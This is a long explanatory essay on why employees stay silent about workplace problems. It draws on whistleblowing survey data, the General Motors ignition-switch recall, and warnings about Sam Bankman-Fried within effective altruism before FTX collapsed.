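The number of reports depends on how many problems there are and what share of them staff report. Suppose one company has 100 problems and its staff report 10% of them, while another has 40 problems and its staff report half. The first company receives 10 reports, half as many as the second, but has 90 unreported problems compared with the second's 20. A board that rewarded managers for receiving few reports would therefore favour the company with more problems, both in total and unreported.

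None of this proves that the reports prevented the lawsuits. A well-run company probably treats its staff and customers better and makes its hotline easier to use, so it would have fewer lawsuits even if nobody called. A company that expects to be sued may discourage staff from putting complaints in writing. All the companies compared had bought a hotline, so the comparison cannot show what happens when a company installs one.

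Lawsuits are an imperfect measure of safety too. A company that hears complaints early can settle them before they reach court, which saves money whether or not it removes the danger. A drop in hotline use can mean that staff are reporting elsewhere. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm update, warns that the US Department of Justice's whistleblower awards may make it harder for companies to get employees to report internally.

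Installing a hotline could make things worse if wrongdoers go unpunished. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) describes a laboratory test of systems in which punishment for misconduct was mild and hesitant, as it usually is in practice. Such a hotline can make a company appear to follow the rules when misconduct is common. Staff may also conclude that reporting is futile when they see that a colleague used the hotline and nothing changed.

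Reports made outside the company also matter. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 for *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees exposed 17% of the cases, more than either auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main US financial regulator. Journalists and industry-specific regulators also uncovered many. The study covers only frauds that came out, so it can't measure how many others employees knew about but didn't report.

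### Psychological safety

The management researcher Amy Edmondson encountered the same puzzle in hospitals in the 1990s. She expected nursing teams with better leadership and working relationships to make fewer medication errors, but their recorded error rates were higher. Her explanation was that their members were more willing to admit and discuss errors. In 1999 she defined psychological safety as a shared belief among the members of a team that it is safe to take interpersonal risks in the team. Such risks include admitting a mistake, asking a question that might sound foolish and contradicting the boss.

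Safety-culture surveys measure psychological safety and related attitudes, typically including whether staff feel free to question people with more authority, whether they think colleagues hold mistakes against them and whether they think managers act on reports. The answers reflect what staff believe about their workplace, so a team can score well while a serious fault goes unnoticed.

Employees may feel unsafe reporting wrongdoing even when management encourages it. In 2010, 63% of US federal employees told the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board that their agency actively encouraged them to report wrongdoing, but only 42% felt they could do so without making their lives harder, and 22% expected praise for it. In Ruth's company, a poster saying "speak up" might lead all eight engineers to agree that the company encourages reporting, without changing whether they expect reporting to make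 their lives harder or earn them praise.

Psychological safety mainly reduces the fear of speaking up. Ruth may feel safe with a friendly manager and still say nothing because the manager has no budget for a night shift. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes a laboratory experiment and two surveys by Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan, in which feeling powerless played a key role in people's silence. Hussain and colleagues' results for teams on good terms with their manager suggest that safety may even increase redundancy, where people stay quiet because they assume a colleague will speak up.

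People with power also keep quiet, so powerlessness can't explain all silence. In EY's *Global Integrity Report*, 43% of board members had chosen not to report concerns about misconduct in the previous two years, compared with 19% of employees. The gap may arise because board members come across more misconduct, since a director who didn't report one problem out of ten counts towards the 43% just as much as one who didn't report the only problem she saw.

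### What reporting costs

In both 1992 and 2010, about 36% of US federal employees who felt they had been identified as the source of a report said that managers had retaliated against them or threatened to. Fewer than half of those who reported something in 2010 thought they had been identified. If the rest faced no retaliation or threats, about 15% of everyone who reported something did. Of those who felt they had been identified in 2010, 44% said that nothing had happened to them, and only 7% said that management had given them credit.

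Retaliation was often hard to prove. In the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's 2010 survey of current employees, 64% of those who reported reprisals or threats said that colleagues or managers had shunned them, and 54% described verbal harassment or intimidation. Half had received a poor performance appraisal. About 9% said they had lost their jobs, which puzzled the Board because the survey could have reached dismissed people only if an agency had taken them back. Such a survey will therefore miss many of the people who suffered most.

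Famous cases distort the picture in the opposite direction. In the frauds that Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied, 82% of the employees whose names became public said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their responsibilities change significantly. These employees had exposed major frauds, often by going outside the company. Most people who report something tell a supervisor and are never publicly named, so Ruth would be wrong to apply the 82% to a conversation with her manager about the rota.

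Surveys of reporters have another selection problem, because people decide whether to report partly by guessing what will happen to them. Suppose managers would punish 50 of 100 potential reporters. If all 100 report, the retaliation rate is 50%. If 25 of those 50 expect punishment and keep quiet, managers punish 25 of the 75 who report, and the rate falls to 33% even though managers are no more tolerant.

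Something like this may have happened in the United States. In the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *Global Workplace Survey* (2018), 69% of employees said they had reported misconduct they saw, a high point. Yet 44% of reporters said they had suffered retaliation, twice the 2013 figure. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative (2025) found that since 2020 employees had perceived less retaliation, but those who saw misconduct had become less likely to report it. If retaliation had become rarer and fear were the main barrier, reporting should have risen. Either the people most at risk had stopped reporting, or something other than fear was keeping employees quiet.

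Ruth may learn more about her risk of retaliation from her managers' attitudes than from her own character. In 2005 Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Chockalingam Viswesvaran combined 26 samples covering 18,781 people, and concluded that features of the workplace might best predict retaliation. They also found that personal, workplace and other factors predicted what people said they would do more accurately than what they did. This is one reason to trust the Board's 1992 answers, which came from people who had actually stayed silent, more than its 2010 answers about a hypothetical situation.

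Payments can offset some of what people lose by reporting. Economists tracked up to 1,168 people who had brought cases under the False Claims Act, a US law that pays people for evidence that someone has defrauded the government. Their long-term income fell by about $6,500 a year, or 8.6%, but their expected payment was about $140,000, roughly 21 years of the lost income. Ruth could expect no such payment for reporting that nobody watches a test system at night.

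Anonymity may offer her more. In 2010, 80% of federal employees said it would be important to be able to report without giving their names. But inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside US agencies, told the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board that wrongdoers often work out the source from circumstantial evidence. One advised against anonymity when only a handful of people know the facts. An anonymous report is therefore safer when more people know about the concern. On the Monday, only Ruth had noticed the gap, so only she could have written an unsigned note, but once all eight engineers know, any of them could have written it.

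### Reporting channels at AI companies

There is far less evidence about AI companies. *Call on AI Companies*, a campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, draws on interviews with current and former insiders. It reports that many employees don't know, understand or trust their company's internal channels. One insider felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedure, and another expected that using it would lead to subtle consequences rather than dismissal. Campaigners are likely to hear from people who are already dissatisfied, so these interviews can't show how common such views are.

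A survey could give a better idea. AIWI, a non-profit that works on protections for employees of AI companies, designed an anonymous one with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. Its questions cover which concerns people could raise, what stops them, how the company evaluates concerns and which channels exist. Respondents need not name their employer, which reduces their risk but makes it harder to check that they work at one of the six. Those who respond may also differ from colleagues who do not, perhaps because they worry more about safety or trust outsiders more.

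According to AIWI, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns after revelations about clauses that restricted what departing staff could say about the company. The revised version, *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), protects employees' right to raise issues about AI safety, the law or company policies. Including AI safety matters because a dangerous decision about a model may not break any law.

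Other companies have disclosed less. *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), part of a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found that Google DeepMind had no public whistleblowing policy. Its parent company's code of conduct lists reporting channels and forbids retaliation, for contractors as well as employees. Google privately gave the institute further details, including time limits for investigations.

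Companies also differ in who receives reports. In the Future of Life Institute's *Survey Responses* (2025), one company listed only its human resources department and direct disclosure to an authority. Another also listed board members, its chief compliance or risk officer, its lawyers and an independent third party. An engineer worried about a decision by senior managers has more reason to trust the second arrangement, because a board member or an outsider doesn't answer to those managers.

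A written promise not to retaliate addresses fear, but employees who expect nothing to change need to see what happened to earlier reports. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes a request that companies publish how often staff use internal channels and how each case ends. At the time, OpenAI was the only major AI company that had published its whistleblowing policy, and it had not committed to releasing this information. Outcomes would be more useful than the number of reports, since a low number could mean either few problems or few people willing to report them.

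### Fear, futility and redundancy compared

The 1992 survey allows a rough estimate of how much each reason mattered. Half of the federal employees who had seen wrongdoing stayed silent, and 12% of those said someone else had already reported it. If they had all reported it too, the reporting rate would have risen from 50% to 56%. The same calculation gives about 67% for employees who feared retaliation and almost 80% for those who thought nothing would be done. These are upper limits, because someone who ticked two reasons might have stayed silent for either one alone.

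The figure for redundancy leaves out an important group, the people in a volunteer's dilemma who stay silent because they hope someone else will report. The Board asked whether someone else had already reported the activity. Ruth doesn't know whether a colleague has told the manager, so she could not honestly tick that box. She would have to choose another reason or none, even if she had spent the whole month waiting for one of the others to speak.

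An employee who thinks a report would be redundant can also look like one who thinks it would be futile. One federal employee wrote in 1992 of not telling supervisors about waste because they seemed to know already and had chosen to ignore it. That employee would probably have ticked "nothing would be done", although the reason was a belief that the supervisors already knew. If they had known nothing, a single report might have been enough to stop the waste.

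Even so, futility and fear are better supported as the main reasons people stay silent. They come first in surveys of different workforces, and the long-serving employees who could afford to lose their jobs reported more, as we would expect if fear keeps people silent. The evidence for redundancy is stronger in experiments than in surveys, partly because few surveys measure it properly. Some of the 12% were presumably right that a colleague had reported the problem, and in those cases managers had heard about it anyway.

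## General Motors and the faulty ignition switch

An investigation at the US car maker General Motors (GM) followed one fault through a company, which surveys of individual people's reasons for silence can't do. Engineers complained about an ignition switch in 2004, but GM didn't recall it until 2014. GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, his statement to the US Senate, reports that his team interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected more than 41 million documents (Valukas, 2014). He also chaired a law firm that acted as GM's outside counsel (Insurance Journal, 2014), and critics found his account too kind to the company.

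### How the switch failed

The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt, the Saturn Ion and several other small cars took too little force to turn, so a heavy key ring or a jolt could move it from Run to Accessory or Off while the car was moving. The engine then cut out, and the driver lost power steering and power brakes. If the car crashed in that state, the airbags might not inflate, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. General Motors Company*.

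GM slides in the records of the U.S. House of Representatives (2014) describe cars that left the road or hit something small shortly before a more serious impact. The first jolt could turn the key and leave the driver without an airbag in the later impact.

GM at first linked 13 deaths to the switch and later acknowledged 15. The fund GM set up to compensate victims accepted claims for 124 deaths, which Bloomberg (2015) gives as a minimum.

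### From the first complaints to the recall

Ray DeGiorgio, the engineer responsible for the switch, approved it in 2002 knowing that it fell short of GM's specification, according to Automotive News Europe's *Blame for 'switch from hell' falls heavily on one GM engineer* (2014). He made that decision without a committee, and the colleagues who later investigated the Cobalt did not learn of it until 2013.

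In 2004 another engineer, Gary Altman, complained that the ignition could slip out of the Run position. DeGiorgio dismissed several possible changes because the switch was already "very fragile", according to The Truth About Cars' *Too Big To Fail, Too Confused To Operate* (2014). A problem report dated 29 October warned that the key might turn while the car was moving. Other GM slides released by the U.S. House of Representatives (2014) show that the company closed this report without action, on the false grounds that the part met requirements.

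Early in 2005 the problem went to two committees that considered changes to cars already in production. One, the Vehicle and Process Integration Review (VAPIR), included engineers from different parts of the vehicle so that they would recognise when a fault in one system affected another. On 28 February GM warned dealers, but not owners, that drivers could accidentally turn off the ignition and stall. It told dealers to advise customers to take unnecessary items off their key rings. A presentation to VAPIR the next day listed two "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch itself (Valukas, 2014, *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*).

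Engineers also rejected a change to the key's head that would have cost less than a dollar a car. In June 2005 GM assured the public that the fault was not a safety concern. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York reports both facts in *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors*, its summary of the later criminal case.

In 2006, DeGiorgio approved a stronger switch but kept the old part number. From 2007, GM staff noticed that airbags were failing to inflate in Cobalts, and that the accident figures differed sharply between cars from before and after the 2008 model year. As far as they knew, all these cars had the same switch, so the switch could not explain the difference. DeGiorgio later told GM's safety engineers that he had never changed it.

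By 2011 staff knew of a pattern and knew that the switch might be to blame. GM's outside lawyers warned that the company might have to pay punitive damages for its delay. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, some supervisors and company lawyers knew by the spring of 2012 that the switch could disable the airbags, and they knew of several fatal crashes. The law firm Cooley's *DealBook Column Addresses Role of Counsel* recounts that a newly hired lawyer asked that year why there had been no recall.

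The investigation made little progress until 2013, when an expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer took the switches apart and compared them. GM took ten more months to act. Its Field Action Decision Committee, which decided on recalls, reviewed the matter on 17 December and asked follow-up questions about how much force turned the key and how much knee room drivers had. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) reports that nobody told the committee about the deaths straight away. The committee decided on a recall on 31 January 2014. According to the company's account in DBusiness' *GM Receives ‘Brutally Tough’ and ‘Deeply Troubling’ Report*, GM's top executives learned of the matter only after that decision.

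A US car maker must notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator, within five working days of determining that a defect affects safety. According to prosecutors, GM took about 20 months. GM had estimated in its own slides that replacing the switches would cost $37.7 million, but it paid a civil penalty of $35 million and forfeited another $900 million. Prosecutors charged no individuals.

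### The nod, the salute and the words to avoid

Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, told Valukas's team about a habit called the GM nod, in which everyone at a meeting agrees to a plan, then leaves with no intention of carrying it out. Another GM official described the GM salute, in which people cross their arms and point outwards at others to show that somebody else is responsible. Corporate Compliance Insights' *How to Ruin a Powerhouse* discusses both.

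The salute resembles the diffusion of responsibility seen in laboratory experiments, except that people openly say the job is someone else's. The nod is harder to interpret, because each person might expect one of the others to carry out the plan, or all of them might know that nobody will. Either way, the nod can mislead the person who raised the concern. If Ruth's manager nodded and promised to fix the rota, Ruth would stop asking, and so would any colleague who heard about the promise.

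GM also trained its engineers how to write about faults. Slides from January 2008, attached to NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014), list dozens of words to avoid. These include "Kevorkianesque" and "rolling sarcophagus", but also words engineers might need, such as "safety", "serious", "dangerous" and "failure". The slides suggest replacing "problem" with "issue", "condition" or "matter", and "defect" with "does not perform to design". Under these rules, an engineer who thought the switch had a dangerous defect would have to call it a condition that did not perform to design and had potential safety implications.

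The motive seems to have been fear of lawsuits. The slides quote an internal DaimlerChrysler memo that lawyers had used against the company at a trial, and they tell engineers to imagine their own words in a major newspaper. They also sensibly tell engineers to give precise facts and make sure that product risks are dealt with. But someone with hundreds of reports to read needs to know which ones describe a danger, and one comment that the slides class as unhelpful stated that a fault had almost caused an accident.

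Three years before this training session, engineers had already decided that the stalls were harmless, so the session can't explain why they did. At most, it made that decision harder to reconsider.

### Whether everyone was waiting for someone else

Corporate Compliance Insights interprets the case as a bystander problem, in which each person apparently believed that the hard decision belonged to somebody else. Valukas's findings support part of this interpretation. According to NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014), he wrote that the switch had passed through an "astonishing number of committees" and that he could not establish who had made the decisions.

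In the early years, people did speak up. Unlike Ruth's manager, who may never have heard about the night gap, GM's engineers had heard about the stalls repeatedly by March 2005. Even a journalist had run into the fault. The Cobalt's chief engineer heard about it and asked another manager to look into it, and they decided it was not a safety issue, according to Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence*.

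The more important failure at this stage was that engineers classified the fault as a matter of customer satisfaction, partly because they wrongly believed that drivers could still steer after a stall. A committee that thinks a fault is an inconvenience will ask whether the fix is worth the money. Valukas concluded that the engineers focused on cost because they did not understand that the fault was a safety defect.

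To see the full danger, somebody had to know both that the key could slip into Accessory and that the airbags did not inflate when it was there. The engineers who investigated the stalls in 2004 and 2005 knew the first fact but not the second. GM's databases held information that would have helped staff connect the two. Philosophers use the term distributed knowledge for what a group would know if its members pooled what each of them knew. It is weaker than shared knowledge, because no single member needs to know all of it. The stalls were a known concern at GM by 2005, but the threat to the airbags was not, so engineers who had not recognised that threat could not have been relying on colleagues to report it.

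The unchanged part number is further evidence against a simple bystander explanation. Investigators were looking for a cause, and the part number gave them reason to rule out the right one. Naming an owner is the usual remedy when everyone leaves a problem to someone else. Nobody owned the decision to recall, but the switch did have an owner, DeGiorgio, and he misled the investigators who asked him about it.

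The bystander explanation fits the period after the spring of 2012 better, because engineers, supervisors and lawyers by then knew about the airbags and each could expect someone else to start a recall. But according to prosecutors, GM staff deliberately kept the investigation "offline", outside the normal recall process, until they could present the problem with an explanation and a way to handle it. People merely waiting for a colleague to act would have no reason to do this.

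Some critics reject the idea that GM's engineers misunderstood the danger. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, told Valukas that he had left out material showing that GM's highest managers considered stalling a safety defect. Its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* adds that stalling had led to more than 300 safety recalls and that GM had lost a court case on this point. Lawyers for the family of Brooke Melton, whose case helped bring about the recall, say company documents reveal a cover-up, according to ABA Journal's *Documents show GM knew of ignition-switch issue*.

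If the critics are right, GM already had enough information to justify a recall in 2005, and the airbags were only an additional reason. Valukas found no deliberate cover-up. In 2015 GM admitted that it had failed to disclose the defect and had misled consumers. But the criminal charge of concealment covers only 2012 to 2014, so it doesn't settle what the engineers believed in 2005.

### What another report could have changed

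In 2005, another complaint about stalling would probably have achieved nothing, since GM already knew about the stalls and had decided that they were not dangerous. A short memo explaining that the airbags did not work when the ignition was in Accessory might have changed the outcome. VAPIR's members were there to spot this kind of connection, and if they had seen the fault as a threat to life, they would have had much less reason to argue about a dollar a car.

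A report that the switch had changed in 2006 could have prevented years of confusion. But DeGiorgio, the person best placed to write it, was concealing the change, and making it easier or safer for staff to report would not have persuaded him to disclose it. GM's investigators could have found the change without him by taking apart an old switch and a new one, as the outside expert eventually did.

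From 2012 the missing step was escalation. Telling another investigator or lawyer who already knew would have added little, but a report to the board or to NHTSA might have forced a decision. An anonymous source cited in *GM board launches formal probe after recall debacle* (Huddleston, 2014) said that board members had never received the internal reports on the switches. The newly hired lawyer questioned something that colleagues had got used to, as newcomers are well placed to do, but the recall was still more than a year away.

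Fear may have made employees less likely to escalate concerns. The record of a U.S. Senate hearing on the recalls reprints an article about a whistle-blower whom GM had silenced. This is weak evidence about the switch itself, and Valukas's summary puts more weight on confusion, poor management and a lack of urgency.

### The people outside GM who worked it out

A Wisconsin state trooper and a team at Indiana University, investigating a 2006 crash that killed two teenagers, connected the switch to the airbags years before GM did. Both found that the Cobalt's ignition had been in the Accessory position before the impact, which had disabled the airbags. GM had their reports on file, and the reports were also public, but Jalopnik reports that nobody at the company read them until 2013. Sending GM another copy would not have helped unless somebody there had the job of reading it.

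These outsiders had far less information than GM, but they asked a better question. They asked why airbags had failed and worked back to the key, whereas GM's engineers had asked how to prevent an annoying stall cheaply. The outsiders also had no earlier decision about the fault to defend.

Safety information can also go unused after a company reports it to a regulator. According to the Center for Auto Safety, GM had reported to NHTSA 2,004 claims of death or injury in the recalled models by the end of 2013. The regulator had not ordered a recall by then.

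### What GM changed

GM dismissed 15 employees and disciplined five others. According to General Motors' *GM Safety Initiatives Listed* (2014), the company also put vehicle safety under a single vice-president, hired 35 more safety investigators and started Speak Up for Safety, a programme that encourages employees to report potential safety issues quickly. NHTSA required GM to enforce its ban on retaliation against employees who report possible defects, and to disavow its earlier advice on wording in new training.

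Encouraging reports addresses only part of what went wrong, because GM had received plenty of complaints about the switch. Other changes address the main failures more directly. Under the NHTSA order, GM may not delay a recall meeting because it hasn't found the exact cause or a remedy, and it must ensure that safety staff can promptly reach the people with authority to order a recall. Because GM's lawyers had known about the crashes for years, a monitor appointed under the 2015 settlement reviewed whether engineering analyses from lawsuits reached the people who could order a recall.

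There is little public evidence on whether Speak Up for Safety works. At the U.S. Senate hearing, a senator called GM's record number of recalls a good sign. As with hotline reports, a high count can mean that a company is finding more of its faults. But GM was also under pressure from NHTSA, Congress and prosecutors, and its new investigators would probably have found more faults even if no other employee had spoken up. It would be more useful to know how many recalls began with an employee's report and how long GM took to decide after receiving it, which was more than nine years for the ignition switch.

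## Concerns about Sam Bankman-Fried among effective altruists before FTX failed

Unlike General Motors, where a committee could order a recall, effective altruism has no body with that kind of authority. It is a social movement whose members try to use reason to do as much good as possible, and they work for many separate charities, companies and universities. Some take highly paid jobs to give the money away, which they call earning to give. The most famous of these was Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran a cryptocurrency trading firm called Alameda Research and, from 2019, an exchange called FTX that held customers' money while they traded. By 2021 he was the richest person under thirty in the world, with an estimated $22.5 billion, according to London Review of Books' *Going Infinite* (2023).

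FTX lent customers' deposits to Alameda, which then lost money on its trades. Both firms collapsed in November 2022 with more than $8 billion of customers' money missing, and a US court convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023.

### The split at Alameda

TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* (2023) draws on documents and interviews with seven people. Alameda began in late 2017 with money from effective altruist donors, and almost all its early staff belonged to the movement. By April 2018, four of its executives wanted Bankman-Fried to leave. In a document they wrote before confronting him, they accused him of misreporting numbers, hiding poor performance from investors and lying for his own gain. Naia Bouscal, a former software engineer there, said that Alameda had no clear record of its trades and didn't know how much money it had. The executives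 offered to buy him out and threatened to resign if he refused. He refused, and they left, along with about half of the 30 employees.

Bankman-Fried's co-founder Tara Mac Aulay and others took their concerns to three prominent effective altruists: Will MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism; Nick Beckstead, who later ran FTX's charitable fund; and Holden Karnofsky, who helped lead the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. According to TIME's sources, Mac Aulay told them that Bankman-Fried was dishonest, had inappropriate relationships with subordinates and had taken full ownership of a firm he had promised to share.

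So some people did take their concerns to the most influential people they could reach. But none of the three could dismiss Bankman-Fried from his own firm. They could only decline his money, refuse to endorse him or try to get him off the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism, where he sat until 2019. In 2018 the board considered allegations about his business practices and took no action, according to Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* (2022).

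Others kept quiet, including one early employee who told TIME that Bankman-Fried's standing in the movement discouraged criticism, especially from people who hoped to work for its organisations. That describes fear rather than diffusion of responsibility, although none of these organisations employed the person at the time.

### What the leaders say they heard

MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer TIME's detailed questions because an investigation was under way, and Karnofsky did not reply. After the trial, MacAskill (2024) gave his account in *Personal reflections on FTX*. He says he heard about the dispute only after it happened, from people who called Bankman-Fried reckless, uninterested in management and unwilling to accept lower returns, and who expected Alameda to fail. When Alameda and FTX made fortunes, MacAskill thought that the critics had been mistaken or that Bankman-Fried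 had matured. Some of the critics apparently came to think so too, since they later traded on FTX, advised its charitable fund or took its grants.

TIME's sources say they warned MacAskill about dishonesty as well as bad management, and began doing so before the confrontation in April. *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership…* (2024), a review of the public record posted on the movement's online forum, sets out these conflicts. The critics' later dealings with FTX are also weak evidence that they had stopped worrying, because, as one reader replied to MacAskill, they had a financial reason to stay close to FTX.

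Effective Ventures, the parent organisation of the Centre for Effective Altruism, hired the law firm Mintz to investigate. Mintz's lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents. Robinson (2023) reported in *EV updates* that the lawyers had found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures knew of the fraud. Halperin (2023), who led the investigation, added that witnesses at the trial had named only four people who knew: Bankman-Fried and the three colleagues who testified against him.

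This finding does not establish what people at Effective Ventures knew about Bankman-Fried's honesty or his accounts. The organisation withheld further details to protect confidences and legal privilege. Rebecca Kagan, who resigned from its board in protest, wrote that some leaders had ignored warning signs and promoted him as a good person. The Charity Commission (2024), which regulates charities in England and Wales, found no improper conduct by the British charity's trustees, but found that they had no formal process for identifying conflicts of interest. *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (2024) acknowledges that the organisation made mistakes that hurt the community.

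### Three things people could have known

TIME writes that Bankman-Fried's behaviour was an "open secret" by the end of 2018. Whether that is true depends on which behaviour it means.

| The concern | Who knew of it, according to public accounts | From when |
|---|---|---|
| He lied to colleagues, broke promises and managed badly | Early Alameda staff and, according to TIME, the leaders they told | 2018 |
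| His firms kept poor accounts and took reckless risks | The same staff, and later a few other members with separate information | 2018, then 2021 |
| FTX was using its customers' money | Bankman-Fried and three colleagues | 2019 at the earliest |

Prosecutors date the fraud from 2019, so nobody who left Alameda in 2018 could have seen it there. The former employees who spoke to TIME say they did not warn of any specific crime or foresee fraud on this scale.

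In conversation, one phrase can cover all three concerns. Suppose that Anna, Ben and Carla, three invented effective altruists, meet in 2021. Anna has heard that Bankman-Fried lies to his staff, Ben thinks FTX is so careless that it may go bankrupt, and Carla has only read that crypto is risky. Anna says that everyone knows about "the Sam stuff", and the other two nod. Each now believes the others share their concern, but there is no single fact about Bankman-Fried that all three know. Anna may also conclude that the other two have heard about the lying and don't mind it. After FTX collapses, her remark will sound as if all three had known about the fraud, though none of them had.

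In *TIME article discussion*, a thread on the movement's forum, one member who had learned similar details in early 2022 recalled reacting strongly because nobody seemed to be acting on "all of these warning flags". Another member asked which flags these were and what would count as inaction.

### Messinger's reasons for speaking anyway

Six months after FTX collapsed, Messinger (2023) wrote in *But "everyone knows"!* about why effective altruists find it hard to report what "everyone knows". There seems to be nobody left to tell, and it's easy to assume that people have already considered the concern in their decisions. She gives four reasons to raise the concern anyway.

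Messinger's first point is that the speaker may be wrong about who knows. She often sees this with gossip, because what everyone knows in the San Francisco Bay Area is very different from what everyone knows in London. FTX may be an example. A commenter on MacAskill's post who tried to discuss new concerns about FTX in 2021 thinks most of those concerns may never have reached MacAskill, partly because people saw him as a supporter of Bankman-Fried.

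People may also be wrong about what others know. Messinger gives the example of "the FTX stuff", a vague shorthand that she says could mean a million different things. The speaker and listener think they understand each other, or the listener nods along to avoid looking ignorant. Anna could have prevented the misunderstanding by replacing "the Sam stuff" with "he lies to his staff", which is hardly longer.

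People may not think of something they know when they make a decision, because they have forgotten it or are busy. The same commenter had told one person that FTX was spending its dollars recklessly, including on propping up the price of its own tokens, and that Bankman-Fried was still taking large risks. That person later forgot most of this. *The New Yorker* reported that in July 2022 someone told a private Slack group of leaders that a government official had been investigating Bankman-Fried. One participant remembered little response beyond thanks, and MacAskill says he does not recall seeing the warning.

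Messinger's last reason is the bystander effect, in which everyone assumes that somebody else is handling the problem. The person who posted the Slack warning imagined that people working full-time on public relations were already dealing with it, but passed the warning on in case they weren't, which is roughly what Messinger recommends. The assumption may well have been wrong, since it seems to have been nobody's job to investigate, and having more people know about the problem could not make up for that. One member had taken concerns to the movement's community health team, which was short of staff. Another replied that the team dealt mainly with relations between people and would not have been equipped to assess a business.

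These reasons explain the later silence better than they explain the events of 2018, when the leaders heard the complaints directly. According to an email that TIME saw, MacAskill dismissed concerns about Bankman-Fried's trustworthiness as "rumor". Repeating a complaint does little to persuade someone who doubts it, but a signed account with dates, or a copy of the executives' document, might have done more.

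Messinger cautions that public discussion takes up a community's energy. Some concerns are not worth that effort, and people can act on others privately. Publicity can also make private talk more guarded. In *Insider EA content in Gideon Lewis-Kraus's recent New Yorker*, a forum discussion, one member complained that leaking Slack messages to a journalist destroyed trust. Another replied that a leak about misused customer money could have saved billions. Both may be right, since the Slack messages were mostly about reputation and contained no evidence of the fraud. Messinger's advice to check what everyone knows takes much less effort than public discussion or a leak, because Anna need only ask Ben what he has heard and whether anyone is dealing with it.

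### "Everybody knows" as a way to end a conversation

Messinger is writing for people who keep quiet because they sincerely believe that everyone knows. She links to a 2019 essay by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who is much more suspicious of people who say "everybody knows". He thinks they are rarely making an honest mistake and are usually trying to stop others from objecting or asking for evidence.

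Mowshowitz describes four overlapping ways the phrase works. It can replace evidence with the supposed agreement of other people, and it can make anyone who asks a question look stupid. It can also imply that people who don't know don't count, so if they are cheated, it is their own fault. Finally, it can spread a claim by presenting it as already accepted. He adds that defenders of a fraud deny it at first, but when the evidence becomes too strong, they say that everybody knew, so the critic is wasting everyone's time.

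His third use matters for FTX, because almost none of FTX's customers were among the "everyone" who had heard about the Alameda split. Someone who said in 2021 that everyone knew crypto exchanges were dangerous would have left out the people with the most to lose.

Still, Messinger's explanation of a sincere mistake fits the published accounts better than Mowshowitz's explanation of a deliberate tactic. TIME's sources describe leaders who treated the complaints as rumour or as one person's word against another's, which is nearly the opposite of saying that everybody already knew. Readers of Mowshowitz's essay also pointed out that people can say "everybody knows" honestly. Once a group openly accepts that someone is a liar, its members can stop arguing about it and protect themselves together, but the effective altruists who distrusted Bankman-Fried never reached that point.

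### What a public statement could have said

In 2019, former Alameda executives could truthfully have written that they and half the staff had left the year before, that they believed Bankman-Fried had misled investors, and that the firm had not kept proper accounts, but not that FTX was taking its customers' money. By 2021, honest critics would also have had to say that they had expected Alameda to fail and that it had instead made a fortune.

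The commenter with the newer concerns could have told customers something more useful. In November 2021 this person privately estimated a 10% chance per year that FTX's customers would lose their money. If that meant losing everything, a customer would have had to earn about 11% a year on the deposit to break even. But the forecast was one person's judgement and concerned hacks and bad investments rather than fraud. The commenter lowered it to 5% in March 2022, and lost some of their own savings when FTX went bankrupt.

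The legal risk of speaking out is hard to judge. A former employee who left in 2018 writes in *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article* (2023) that the severance agreement had no clause against criticising the firm. Bankman-Fried accepted that this employee was telling recruits not to join. Publicly accusing him of lying would be riskier, because a billionaire can afford to sue and the critic may have to pay for a defence even if the accusation is true. MacAskill gave the risk of lawsuits, including baseless ones, as a reason for his long silence after the collapse.

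The personal risk was clearer. In under nine months of 2022, FTX's charitable fund gave more than $160 million to causes in the movement, so a critic's next employer might well depend on Bankman-Fried's money. One person who had warned others told TIME that Bankman-Fried had threatened to destroy them and said the movement's leaders would believe him. The former employee with the severance agreement had a very different experience, so the threat may not have been typical. Even after the collapse, an anonymous effective altruist quoted in *RobBensinger's Shortform* said that everyone was reluctant to say anything in public.

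Depositors would probably have missed a post on the movement's forum, since few of them had reason to read it. A newspaper story could have reached more of them, but they might not have acted on it. The forum user sol3 2 points out that in July 2022 the crypto press reported bankruptcy records showing that Alameda owed $377 million to Voyager, a failed crypto lender. FTX kept operating for four more months. A few people watching the firms' balance sheet closely did withdraw everything days before the collapse. Figures about where the money was seem to have prompted at least some customers to withdraw, and they would have learned much less from an old story about a dispute between founders.

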